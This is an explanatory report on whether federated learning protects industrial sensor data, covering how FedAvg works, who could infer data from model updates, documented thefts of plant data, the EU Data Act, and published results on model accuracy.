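# Privacy of Industrial Sensor Data and the Limits of Federated Learning

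## Industrial sensor data and how federated learning trains on them

The industrial Internet of Things (industrial IoT) consists of networked sensors, controllers and machines in factories, power grids, pipelines and similar facilities. It is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Early OT ran on isolated networks with its own protocols, but low-cost Ethernet, internet protocol and wireless devices are replacing the older proprietary equipment, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Sensor readings that once stayed in a control room now reach head offices, suppliers and cloud services.

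Companies want to train machine-learning models on sensor readings, mostly to predict breakdowns, but many do not want to share them. Federated learning trains one shared model across several data holders, each of which keeps its own data and sends out only changes to the model. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016 for mobile phones, and industrial engineers have since adopted it. Whether it keeps a factory's data private depends on who receives those changes and what they can infer from them.

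### The path of one reading

A vibration sensor bolted to a pump's bearing housing detects changes in vibration as the bearing wears. It sends a signal to a controller, usually a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, which compares measurements with target values and sends commands to motors and valves. At this stage, only people with access to the control network can see the reading, such as control engineers, a maintenance technician with a laptop, or an intruder who has broken into the network.

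A supervisory system then collects the sensor data. In pipelines and water networks, a control server polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST's example is every 5 or 60 seconds) and displays the values to operators. The readings also go into a historian, a database of process measurements over time. An outsider can learn little from a single vibration value, but two years of them, stored beside flow rates, temperatures and motor currents, show when the plant ran, how hard it ran and how often it stopped. Process engineers, production planners and maintenance contractors may have accounts on the historian, and many plants connect their control systems to the corporate network so that business staff can follow production.

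Engineers often place this equipment on the Purdue model, which runs from sensors at Level 0 to the business network at Levels 4 and 5. The historian sits at Level 3. Predictive maintenance typically draws its data from there, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries.

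The vibration data often end up in a vendor's cloud. The vendor, either the pump's manufacturer or a firm that sells monitoring as a service, sends back alerts. Its analysts can see the readings, and perhaps the cloud host's administrators can too, depending on who holds the encryption keys. CISA and its partners point out that a vendor based abroad may also have to obey its own government's directions about the data. Plants do not always have much choice of vendor. NIST notes that support for OT sometimes comes from a single supplier, whose agreement may forbid third-party security products. CISA advises setting out in a data usage policy where the data will be kept and how the vendor will encrypt and store them, since vendors may otherwise train their own models on them.

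None of these steps requires a break-in. The reading spreads because each recipient has a use for it.

CISA and its partners distinguish two kinds of operational technology (OT) data. Engineering documents, such as network diagrams and control logic, stay valuable to an attacker for years. Process measurements, such as pressures, voltages and flow rates, are short-lived by comparison but still give insight into what an organisation is doing. A model trained on these measurements, whether or not the training is federated, may preserve them in statistical form long after the plant would have deleted them.

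### Why plants want a shared model

A model that predicts bearing failure needs examples of bearings that failed, and a well-run plant has few. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (Landau, de Pater and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with aircraft engines. Airlines replace parts before they fail, so the sensors record plenty of normal running and very few complete histories that end in failure. According to *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling* (2025), identifying the faults that do occur takes expert knowledge and expensive downtime, so most industrial datasets contain only a handful of labelled faults.

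*Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (Hu and Fang, 2026) describes how companies could pool their failure histories. Every company uploads its records to one cloud server, which trains a model and returns it to all of them. Many companies refuse because the records may contain proprietary information and operating figures. Uploading also takes a lot of bandwidth, because even a few failure records hold a great deal of data from many sensors. Landau and colleagues report that airlines remain averse to sharing data even after it has been anonymised or processed. Their caution is reasonable. In fault diagnosis, a leak may reveal operating conditions or the severity of a fault, and the company may lose its competitive advantage as a result, according to *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026). For example,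 a rival who knew that a plant's main compressor was close to failing would know when the plant was about to miss deliveries.

In a case study by Landau and colleagues, six airlines trained an engine model together through federated learning, and five of them got more accurate predictions than they got by training alone. The engines were simulated, so the result shows that sharing can help but not how much a real factory would gain. *Personalized Federated Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Privacy-Preserving Modeling of Heterogeneous Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a federated model that classified a metal press's normal and faulty force recordings perfectly after training on 13.77% of the data, where traditional centralised methods needed 75 to 90%. The figures for the centralised methods come from earlier papers rather than a new run under the same conditions, which weakens the comparison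 somewhat.

### Model, parameter, loss, gradient, batch

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means changing these numbers until the formula's predictions come close to the recorded facts.

Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, currently 1.0, and predicts bearing wear by multiplying the vibration level by *w*. A plant record gives a vibration level of 2 and a measured wear of 1.6. The model predicts 2.0, which is 0.4 too high. The loss is a number that measures how bad the prediction is. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 0.16.

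The gradient is how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. For this record it is 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6 (twice the vibration level times the error). It is positive, so the weight should come down, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.16 to 0.84, the prediction becomes 1.68 and the loss drops from 0.16 to 0.0064.

Real models differ mainly in scale. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that introduced federated learning, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) tested networks with 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters for reading handwritten digits. Each network's gradient has one slope for each parameter. Training programs also usually average the gradients over a batch of records before changing the weights, rather than working on one record at a time.

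The vibration reading, 2, is a factor in the gradient, which is why people worry that updates can leak the data used to compute them.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning uses a server that holds the shared model and clients (such as plants, machines or smart meters) that hold the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server chooses which clients will take part, then sends them the current weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects and combines the updates, then applies the result to the shared model. The next round starts from the updated model.

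The aim is a set of weights with a low average loss over everybody's records. McMahan and colleagues describe two ways to get there. In FedSGD, each client *k* computes one gradient, $g_k$, averaged over all its records, and sends it to the server. The server then moves the shared weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of weights at round *t*, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_k$ is the number of records client *k* holds, and $n$ is the total across all clients. A plant with more records has more influence on the updated weights.

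FedSGD is wasteful, because the parties have to communicate for every small step. In FedAvg each client takes many steps by itself. It splits its records into batches, applies $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta g$ for each batch in turn, goes through its whole dataset several times if the designers so choose, and only then sends back its weights. The server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

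The number of local steps is the number of passes times the number of records, divided by the batch size. With five passes and batches of 20, a plant with 300 records takes 75 steps before it sends its updated model, and a plant with 100 records takes 25. If every client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

Averaging separately trained models does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 examples. The average performed poorly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. For this reason, FedAvg starts all clients from the same weights in every round. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a FedSGD-style baseline.

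Now work through one round with two plants and a model of one weight. The shared weight is 1.0, and the server sends it to both. Plant A trains on 300 records and returns 0.8. Plant B trains on 100 records and returns 1.2. The server computes

$$\frac{300 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 1.2}{400} = \frac{240 + 120}{400} = 0.9$$

and 0.9 becomes the shared weight for the next round. A plain average would have given 1.0, no change at all. The weighting lets plant A's larger file pull the result down.

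The server received the weights 0.8 and 1.2, along with the record counts, 300 and 100, that it needed to compute their weighted average. It received no vibration readings, wear measurements or fault reports, but it did learn that A's data pushed the weight down by 0.2 and B's pushed it up by 0.2. With a million weights it would have a million such differences per plant in every round. In *SoK*, a survey of attempts to reconstruct training data from updates, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) stress that the two schemes differ in what the server learns. Under FedSGD the server gets the gradient itself, while under FedAvg it can subtract the weights it sent from the weights it got back, which gives the accumulated change over many steps, a less precise record of the same data.

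Federated systems in practice often send more than the basic scheme requires. European aviation rules require machine-learning models to be validated before use, so Landau and colleagues have each airline test the shared model on records it held back and report the resulting loss, which adds one number per round. In one of their schemes for coping with faulty sensors, the server also forwards every airline's local model to all the other airlines for scoring. Each airline keeps its raw data, but its competitors receive the model it trained on them.

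### Few companies or many devices

McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, and much of their case for privacy depends on having many of them. The server does not need to know which phone sent an update, so phones can send updates anonymously. Adding up many gradients also makes it harder to pick out any one person's data, though McMahan and colleagues concede that attacks remain possible and that clients must still trust the server to some degree.

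Researchers call this arrangement cross-device federated learning. A utility that trains a demand forecast across a million smart meters would be an example. Factories usually fit the other type, cross-silo, which *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) defines as having organisations as clients, generally fewer than a hundred. Avent and colleagues put the usual range at 2 to 100 clients, compared with up to ten billion in the cross-device type. A single company can also form a federation of its own plants if law or policy stops it from centralising their data across regions.

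When a few factories train a model together, the server can see more about each client than when many phones do. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and the server has no fixed identifier for it. A factory takes part in every round under its own name, so the server's operator collects a long series of updates from a client whose business it knows. Sending updates anonymously does little to protect a factory when only one other factory is taking part.

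Factory data also differ from phone data. In phone applications the labels come automatically, because what a person types next is the right answer, but in a factory an expert has to supply them. Clients' machines may also behave differently. Hu and Fang give the example of two companies that use the same bearing, one at 1600 revolutions per minute and the other at 2000. *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the remaining life of machines, reports that plain FedAvg can oscillate during training when clients' sensor data differ in this way. To handle such differences, Hu and Fang let each company keep its own version of the model and add a penalty that draws together the models of companies whose equipment wears out in similar ways. This is a sensible answer to the engineering problem, but it requires the server to compare the companies' models, and so to handle each one individually.

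### Who might try to learn the data

A claim that sensor data is private means little unless it specifies from whom. An outside thief may break into the plant, the server or the connection between them. NIST's list of threats to operational technology includes hostile governments, malicious intruders and disgruntled employees. Thieves also steal plant data where no machine learning is used, and a thief who can reach the historian does not need model updates.

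Most research focuses on the threat from the server's operator. An honest-but-curious operator follows the protocol but studies the updates it receives. Clients cannot detect this because the training looks the same. A malicious operator also interferes with the training, for instance by altering the model it sends out so that the clients' updates reveal more about their data. In an industrial federation, the operator could well be the equipment vendor, which has a commercial interest in knowing how its customers run their machines.

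Another participant may be the adversary, and in cross-silo training that participant may be a direct competitor. Every client receives the shared model in each round it joins. With only two clients, one can use this model to calculate the other's update exactly if it knows how many records each holds. For example, if plant B knows that the new weight is 0.9, that it sent 1.2 from 100 records, and that plant A has 300 records, it can calculate that plant A sent 0.8. Participants can also collude with each other or with the server. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a cryptographic protocol for combining updates, and its guarantees assume that at least two participants stay honest. If only one were honest, the others could subtract their own updates from the total to recover that participant's update.

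The parties with access also include whoever holds the finished model. Avent and colleagues distinguish the engineers and analysts who may see many versions of a model during development from the wider world that receives it afterwards. Some holders can only query the model, while others have the weights and can examine them directly. The European Data Protection Supervisor cautions in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) against assuming that either the updates or the finished model count as anonymous data. In a factory setting, the holders include every participating plant, as well as any plants that buy the model from the vendor without having taken part in the training.

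## How industrial data are stolen, shared and used against their owners

Plants also lose control of their data in ways unrelated to training a model. Intruders copy files from engineers' computers, equipment makers receive readings under maintenance contracts, and since September 2025 an EU law has given customers a right to the data their machines produce. Federated learning can reduce only the risks of gathering training data in one place, so its value to a plant depends partly on how many of the plant's risks are of that kind.

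### What two groups of intruders took in 2025

Dragos, a US company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks, tracks 26 groups that target operational technology and counted 11 of them as active in 2025 (Dragos, 2026). Two of the active groups, which Dragos calls VOLTZITE and AZURITE, copied information about how plants run.

The hacking group VOLTZITE has technical overlaps with Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to the Chinese state. In 2025 VOLTZITE got into the systems of US midstream operators, which pipe oil and gas from the wells towards refineries and customers. It copied configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations, the computers control engineers use to write and load the programs that run the equipment. In slides for the oil and gas industry, Dragos (2026) reports that the group also took sensor readings and other process data. Dragos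 concluded that VOLTZITE wanted to learn which conditions would make a process stop.

These files are more useful together than apart, as a hypothetical compressor station on a gas pipeline illustrates. The controller stops the compressor if the inlet pressure falls too low or a bearing gets too hot. A stolen sensor reading is only a number, such as 47.2. The configuration file identifies it as the inlet pressure in bar and gives the limit, say 45, at which the compressor shuts down. The alarm records show when the pressure has come close to that limit. Someone with all three knows that a drop of 2.2 bar would stop the compressor, and at what times of year the margin is smallest.

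Dragos grades intruders with a two-stage model of attacks on industrial systems. In Stage 1 they gain access and spy, and in Stage 2 they work towards an effect on the physical process. Dragos raised VOLTZITE to Stage 2 because of what the group was doing with engineers' software and files, but does not report that the group shut down any pipelines.

AZURITE had a wider range of victims. Dragos lists manufacturing, defence, automotive, electricity, oil and gas, and government organisations in the United States, Europe, Australia and the Asia-Pacific region. The group took network diagrams, alarm data, controller configurations, process information and operators' passwords, and Dragos has not seen it disrupt anything. In *Securing Oil and Gas OT Operations in 2026*, Dragos judges with "moderate confidence" that AZURITE is collecting material to build attack tools, but its slides for the same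 industry use "almost certainly". The more cautious wording seems right, because a competitor who wanted to copy a production line would want much the same files, and nothing Dragos has published rules out that motive.

Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends to these industries, and outsiders cannot check its account because it does not name the victims. Its account of what the groups copied is probably more reliable than its account of why, which is inference. Known cases may also understate the problem. According to Dragos, VOLTZITE's copying of configuration files looked like ordinary troubleshooting, and a plant that does not already record activity on its control network has little chance of telling the two apart afterwards.

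### How common such losses are

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 practitioners about industrial security in 2026. Of these, 34% reported an incident in their control systems or other operational technology in the previous 12 months, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Defenders caught 41% of incidents within a day, down from more than half in each of the two years before.

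Sources differ slightly on the size of the increase. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, gives the 2025 share as 22%, while Zorz describes the new figure as 1.7 times the old one, which would put 2025 at 20%. Either way, it is the largest one-year jump SANS has recorded.

Muncaster also reports that theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31%. These are probably percentages of the organisations that had an incident, because if they were percentages of all respondents, nearly every organisation with an incident would, implausibly, have lost intellectual property. If so, about 10.5% of all respondents (31% of 34%) suffered such a theft in 2026, against 1.3% a year earlier, an eightfold rise. These are the respondents' own reports, and "intellectual property" could mean a drawing, a recipe or two years of sensor readings. The survey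 is good evidence that industrial know-how is leaking more often, but it does not show how much of that was sensor data.

### What readings reveal by themselves

VOLTZITE took configuration files along with readings, and each helped to interpret the other. Readings can reveal a good deal even without such files. *Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Additive Manufacturing Systems* (Al Faruque, Chhetri and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with the sound of 3D printers that melt plastic and lay it down line by line. Separate motors move the printer along each axis, and the sound changes with the axis and the speed. The researchers recorded the printer, trained models to recognise its movements from the sound, and used the predictions to reconstruct both the object and its instruction file without access to the design.

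On average, the models identified the axis correctly 78.35% of the time and got the length of a movement wrong by 17.82%. With that error, a 50 mm edge would come out at about 41 or 59 mm. A rival could tell from such a copy what kind of part the printer was making, and perhaps roughly how, but could not make one that fitted.

A real production hall is noisier than the single printer in the experiment, and most machines are more complex. But a vibration sensor bolted to a machine picks up much less noise from neighbouring machines than a microphone does. Learning to recognise movements also requires example recordings in which the movements are known. A thief may struggle to get these, but the machine's manufacturer can record as many as it likes on an identical machine in its own workshop.

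Commercial facts are easier to extract than shapes. Suppose a stamping press draws a peak of current at every stroke, and a record of its motor current shows a peak every six seconds for 14 hours a day. The plant is making 8,400 parts a day on that press, which stands idle for the other ten hours. A customer with this record would negotiate the next contract knowing that the plant has room for more orders and probably wants them. A widening gap between strokes could point to a worn tool or a harder material. Drawing these conclusions doesn't require machine learning, a network diagram or any knowledge of the control program. CISA and its partner agencies have this kind of insight in mind when they advise plants to protect their process measurements.

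### What vendors receive with permission

A plant with good security can still lose its data through a supplier with poor security. Engineering firms, system integrators and vendors often hold trusted connections and detailed documentation for many plants at once, so an intruder who compromises one supplier may gain access to dozens of its customers, according to the SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*.

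Suppliers can also use the data themselves. A company that monitors pumps at 40 refineries can compare how hard each refinery runs its pumps. It can also use all their readings to train a model that predicts pump failures, then sell that model to any of them or to other refineries. The refineries may be content with this, since each gets better predictions. But their data also improves a model that their competitors can use, and they may never find out unless the contract covers it.

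In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A plant could therefore start sending data out simply by replacing an old controller. The agencies want operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to describe their products' AI features, list the software components, and disclose where the models run. They also want operators to ask whether a product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over switching the AI features off. Vendors should tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice.

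The agencies recommend that cloud service contracts cover data protection, access controls, incident response and the customer's ability to audit. They also advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, and warn that a central store of operating data would help an attacker.

One recommendation, as summarized by the NSA (2025), is that the plant push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate, instead of giving that system lasting access to the control network. This is good advice for safety, since a compromised AI vendor would have no standing connection to the machines. It does not keep the data secret, because the vendor still receives the readings.

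The guidance is voluntary and assumes that the plant has some bargaining power. Muncaster reports that 58% of the organisations SANS surveyed would have to shut down, or could not operate, within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Only 20% have a fully working programme for managing supplier risks. A plant this dependent on its vendor can ask for a clause against training on its data, but it can hardly threaten to leave. It also has no easy way to check whether the vendor complies, because training on the vendor's servers leaves no trace at the plant. Federated learning is attractive here because, if the readings never reach the vendor, the plant does not have to rely on the vendor's promises about how it will use them.

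### The EU Data Act

In Europe, a plant's rights to its data no longer depend only on contracts. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A user is anyone who owns or rents the product, including a company. Most of the duties fall on the data holder, usually the manufacturer that collects the readings.

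Suppose a plant buys a compressor that streams its readings to the maker's cloud. Under the Act, the plant can ask the maker for those readings and can have them sent to others, such as an independent repair firm or a company that builds maintenance models. Before the Act, the maker could keep the readings to itself and so ensure that only its own technicians could predict the next failure.

Manufacturers worry that the readings will expose their know-how, for example how the compressor's control system saves energy. Under the Act, the parties should first agree on technical and organisational measures to keep the data confidential. If they cannot agree, or the recipient fails to carry out the measures, the manufacturer may withhold the data or suspend the sharing, as long as it gives reasons and notice. Hogan Lovells' *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* explains that the manufacturer may refuse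 outright only in exceptional cases, when disclosure would very probably cause serious economic damage. A user may not use the data to develop a competing product, but may use them to have the original product repaired by a competing service.

These safeguards mostly protect the manufacturer, but the same readings also contain the plant's secrets, such as its output and operating hours. The Act protects those by restricting what the manufacturer may do. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and may not use the data to work out the user's finances, assets or production methods in ways that could harm the user's position in its market. These limits are close to what a plant would want from a pump maker with 40 competing customers. But a plant would have trouble proving a breach, and a customer that depends on the manufacturer may have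 little choice but to sign a contract that permits a great deal. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* calls replacing these provisions with a separate rule on the data holder's use of data one of the most urgent revisions to the Act.

The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The proposal adds another ground for refusing to share trade secrets. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a data holder could refuse if it showed a high risk that entities outside the EU would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose the data. The same would apply to companies inside the EU that such entities control, if the foreign law protects secrets less well than EU law does. The holder would have to substantiate each refusal.

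Critics think this goes too far. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* points out that the existing text requires serious economic damage from the disclosure itself, whereas a high risk of misuse would now be enough to justify refusal. The objection has some force. If a plant chose a monitoring firm owned by an American or Chinese group, a compressor maker that sells a rival service might cite the group's home country as a reason to withhold the data. The requirement to justify each refusal would help only if authorities reviewed the reasons quickly, since a plant with a failing compressor cannot wait long.

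The changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate with the Commission. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany mainly objected that the text protects trade secrets too weakly (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). In September, Austria had called for both clearer rules on requests that involve trade secrets and easier use of non-personal product data in AI (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht*, 2026). These two goals are hard to meet together as long as using data means handing them over.

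### Personal data and trade secrets

Much of the writing on federated learning uses "privacy" to cover two different legal interests. Privacy law, in the EU chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects information about identifiable people. A household's smart-meter readings are personal data because they show when someone is at home. A reactor's temperature is not personal data, so the GDPR does not cover a leak of it, however much the leak costs the company.

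Some factory data are both personal and commercially sensitive. If one operator runs a machine for a whole shift and the roster is available, the machine's stoppages are also a record of that person's work. Removing the operator's name and the link to the roster protects the worker but not the company, because the readings still show how fast the line runs. A plant manager who hears that a vendor has "anonymised" the plant's data should therefore ask what the vendor removed. Changing the definition of personal data would not help the company either, because a reactor's temperature is not personal data under any definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition and the governments have decided to keep it.

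In the EU, trade-secret law protects a reactor's process data if the data are secret, have commercial value because they are secret, and their holder has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that lets a vendor collect its process data without confidentiality terms may fail the last condition and have little trade-secret protection left.

Trade-secret law prohibits acquiring, using or disclosing a secret unlawfully, but a competitor that discovers the same information independently, or by studying a product it lawfully holds, generally does nothing wrong unless a contract forbids it. A federation participant that worked out a competitor's operating conditions from the shared model might therefore argue that it had only examined something it was entitled to have. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, so plants that train together would do better to settle the question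 in their agreement than to rely on the statute.

### Which risks a change of training method could affect

Federated learning changes only whether readings have to leave the plant for model training. The routes in this section differ in how much they depend on readings leaving for this purpose.

| How the data get out | Would federated training change it? |
| --- | --- |
| Intruders copy files and readings from the plant's own computers | No |
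| Someone records sound or power use from outside | No |
| A vendor connects remotely to repair or adjust a machine | No |
| A vendor receives live readings in its cloud to send alerts | Only if the finished model also runs on site |
| A vendor or partner collects many plants' readings to train a model | Yes |
| A thief breaks into that collection | Yes, if nobody keeps a copy for other purposes |
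| A manufacturer passes readings on under the Data Act | Partly, since it can pass on only what it has or can readily obtain |

VOLTZITE and AZURITE belong in the first row. They took files that engineers need on their workstations, and those files would have been there however the company trained its models. Federated learning may even give the plant more to secure, since each site needs a computer that can read the historian and communicate with an outside server.

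Federated training does not keep a plant's sensor readings out of the vendor's cloud if the finished model runs there. Training happens only now and then, but a maintenance model needs fresh readings every day to make predictions. A plant that wants to keep its readings on site therefore has to run the finished model there too, so it is worth asking the vendor whether its product allows this.

The case for federated learning is strongest where plants would otherwise pool years of readings on a common server. The plants keep their readings, so the vendor cannot lose them, sell them or use them to train something else. However, the server and the other participants receive a plant's updates and a model trained partly on its data, which a plant working alone would not have shared. From these they might infer facts such as the plant's defect rate.

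## The view that keeping data on site protects them

Engineers who build federated systems for industry mostly defend them by pointing out that the readings stay on site. *Maximizing Model Generalization for Machine Condition Monitoring with Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives the usual version of this argument, that manufacturers can "train on multiple data sets without exposing sensitive factory data to the server". On this view, a plant that shares only model updates avoids most of the privacy risk.

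### Why a plant would leave its readings where they are

Copying sensor readings to a shared store gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Suppose that in any year thieves have a 5% chance of getting into a plant's own historian and an independent 2% chance of getting into a vendor's central store. Uploading its readings raises the plant's yearly risk of theft from 5% to about 6.9%. If ten plants upload, one break-in at the store exposes the records of all ten. Federated learning removes the shared store, so each plant's risk stays at 5%.

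CISA and its partner agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to create "a more targeted engineering impact", meaning damage fitted to a particular process. For example, readings from 40 pumps of the same model would show how that model behaves near its limits and which sites run it closest to them. VOLTZITE had to get into the pipeline companies' own systems, but might not have needed to if a vendor had stored their data. The warning is plausible given the data intruders already steal, but it is only one sentence in a table of risks, so it is expert judgement rather than a finding from a known attack.

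Control is harder to measure. A plant that has uploaded two years of readings cannot take them back. It can ask the vendor to delete them, but the vendor may already have used them for other purposes. An update is much harder to reuse because it consists of changes to one particular model. The plant can also leave the federation at any time, although the shared model will probably retain what it learned from the plant's data in earlier rounds.

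Perhaps the best argument is that without federated learning, there would often be no shared model at all. *Personalized Federated Learning for Multi-task Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that many factories hesitate to pool fault records even with others under the same owner. Households can be just as wary. The Netherlands halted its compulsory roll-out of smart meters in 2009 over customers' privacy (Rahman, Moriano and colleagues, 2025, *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*). Comparing federated learning with a pooled dataset is therefore a little unfair, since many owners were never going to pool their data.

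### What the European data protection authorities accept

Data protection authorities accept much of this view. In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency wrote in the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* that the method helps with data minimisation, meaning handling no more personal data than the purpose requires, because clients transfer parameters instead of datasets. They add that data owners can control access better, which makes unlawful reuse less likely, and that without central storage a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. They expect these advantages to make organisations with large datasets less reluctant to cooperate.

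The minimisation is only partial, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Clients send less data, but each still processes as much locally as it otherwise would.

The authorities consider updates less risky than full datasets. They write that reconstructing records from updates is complicated, works for only a fraction of the data and may not be possible in most cases. But they do not presume that updates or finished models are anonymous, so whoever is responsible for the data must assess, before each system starts, whether someone could extract information about a person from what the clients exchange. A federated project needs this assessment for its finished model, as a centralised one does, and for every local model the clients send. It also has more computers to defend, and an attacker can target the least secure one.

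The document is a technology briefing, not a policy position of the Supervisor. It also concerns personal data, so a factory whose readings contain none has no duty to make the assessment. The same technical question still applies, and a plant could sensibly ask a vendor whether anyone has tried to extract records from these updates and how hard they tried.

### How good the shared models are

Training a shared model while keeping data on site would be of little use if the model predicted much worse than one trained on pooled data, or no better than the plant's own model. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulations. Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization*, write that few real chemical plants use federated learning and that most studies stop at theory or simulation.

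One exception is a system at ENN Group, a Chinese energy company. *Efficient Training of Large-scale Industrial Fault Diagnostic Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it has trained a fault-prediction model for two coal chemical plants in different cities since February 2022. Each plant stores its vibration data locally and exchanges model updates with ENN's server. The model has 29 million parameters, and ENN limits training traffic to 2 MB per second because other business and operational systems use the same network. With ordinary FedAvg, each retraining moved about 368 GB and took 52 hours. Having the server and the plants send only the parts of the model that had changed most, in compressed form, cut this to 104 GB and 14.5 hours.

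The model's F1 score barely changed, from 85.5% to 85.0%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real faults the model catches, and a perfect model scores 100%. The deployment is good evidence that federated training can run in working plants, but it doesn't show that the plants gained by cooperating, because Chen and colleagues compared two federated methods and did not report results for a pooled model or for each plant's own model.

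Guo and colleagues, who also work at ENN, did compare a shared model with separate ones. They collected vibration data from 13 real pumps in three factories, but simulated the federation on a single server. A model trained separately for each pump had an average F1 of 0.818, and an ordinary federated model reached only 0.831. When the researchers sorted the pumps into two groups by how similar their vibration was and trained a model for each group, the average rose to 0.868.

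Most of the benefit came from rare faults. Where a fault made up less than 5% of a pump's records, F1 rose from 0.543 with separate models to 0.746 when all pumps shared part of the model and each group kept its own final layers. On one pump with few examples of a bearing fault, F1 rose from 0.046 to 0.889. Pumps with plenty of fault records did about as well with separate models, and sometimes better. These figures probably overstate the benefit of federated learning somewhat, because the comparison is with one model per pump, and two of the factories had five pumps each and could have pooled their own pumps' data without anyone else's permission.

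Differences between plants can cancel the benefit. In Hu and Fang's case study with four clients, one shared model did no better than local training for three of them. The first client's median prediction error was 0.485 with the shared model and 0.445 with local training. Letting each client keep its own version of the model cut that error to 0.197, and the other three clients also did best with their own versions.

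Comparisons with pooled data are more favourable. Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, divided a public dataset on milling tools among three simulated sites. The models had to predict how far a tool had worn, in micrometres:

| Training | Average error from sensor signals | Average error from images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled data | 16.40 | 18.06 |
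| Federated | 17.90 | 18.73 |
| Site A alone | 19.21 | 29.97 |
| Site B alone | 33.28 | 35.68 |
| Site C alone | 27.58 | 52.69 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the gains justify the added complexity. That is convincing for images, and for sites B and C. With only sensors, site A would gain 1.3 micrometres from joining, which hardly seems worth a legal agreement with two other firms. For adhesion, where workpiece material sticks to the tool, the federated sensor model had a larger error than any site's own model. The researchers also left out four tools because they had cut a different material, which real factories could not do so easily.

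Other simulations gave mostly similar results. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) reports that federated training among ten clients beat the average client training alone on all four of its datasets, but did better than pooled training on some and worse on others. In the electricity study by Rahman and colleagues, forecasts were most accurate with pooled data, less accurate with federated learning, and least accurate when a meter trained alone. But the simulated meters were up to five portions of one dataset, recorded in a single house near Paris, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare across households with different daily schedules.

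### Whether less data really travels

Supporters also claim that federated learning reduces traffic, which leaves less for an eavesdropper to collect. Becker, Styp-Rekowski and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring in the Industrial Internet of Things*, tested this with vibration data from public bearing experiments and from five machines belonging to an industry partner. Their model learns to reproduce healthy vibration and raises an alarm when its reproduction is poor. They trained it on servers, virtual machines and Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, but not in a factory.

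Over 25 rounds, model traffic was about 6.3 MB per machine, up to 99.2% less than sending the raw recordings. On the partner's machines, F1 was 0.97 or higher, matching an earlier method that needs all the data in one place. However, four of the five machines had only four abnormal measurements each, so these scores depend on very few events.

The saving depends on the size of the model. ENN's 104 GB per retraining is about what one vibration channel would produce in 12 days of continuous recording, at 51,200 readings a second and two bytes per reading. The amount of data sent is also a poor guide to what it contains. One of the partner's machines yielded 1,452 measurements, each with 800 readings on each of three axes. At two bytes per reading, they would take up about 7 MB, roughly as much as the model traffic meant to replace them.

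### What the studies assumed about privacy

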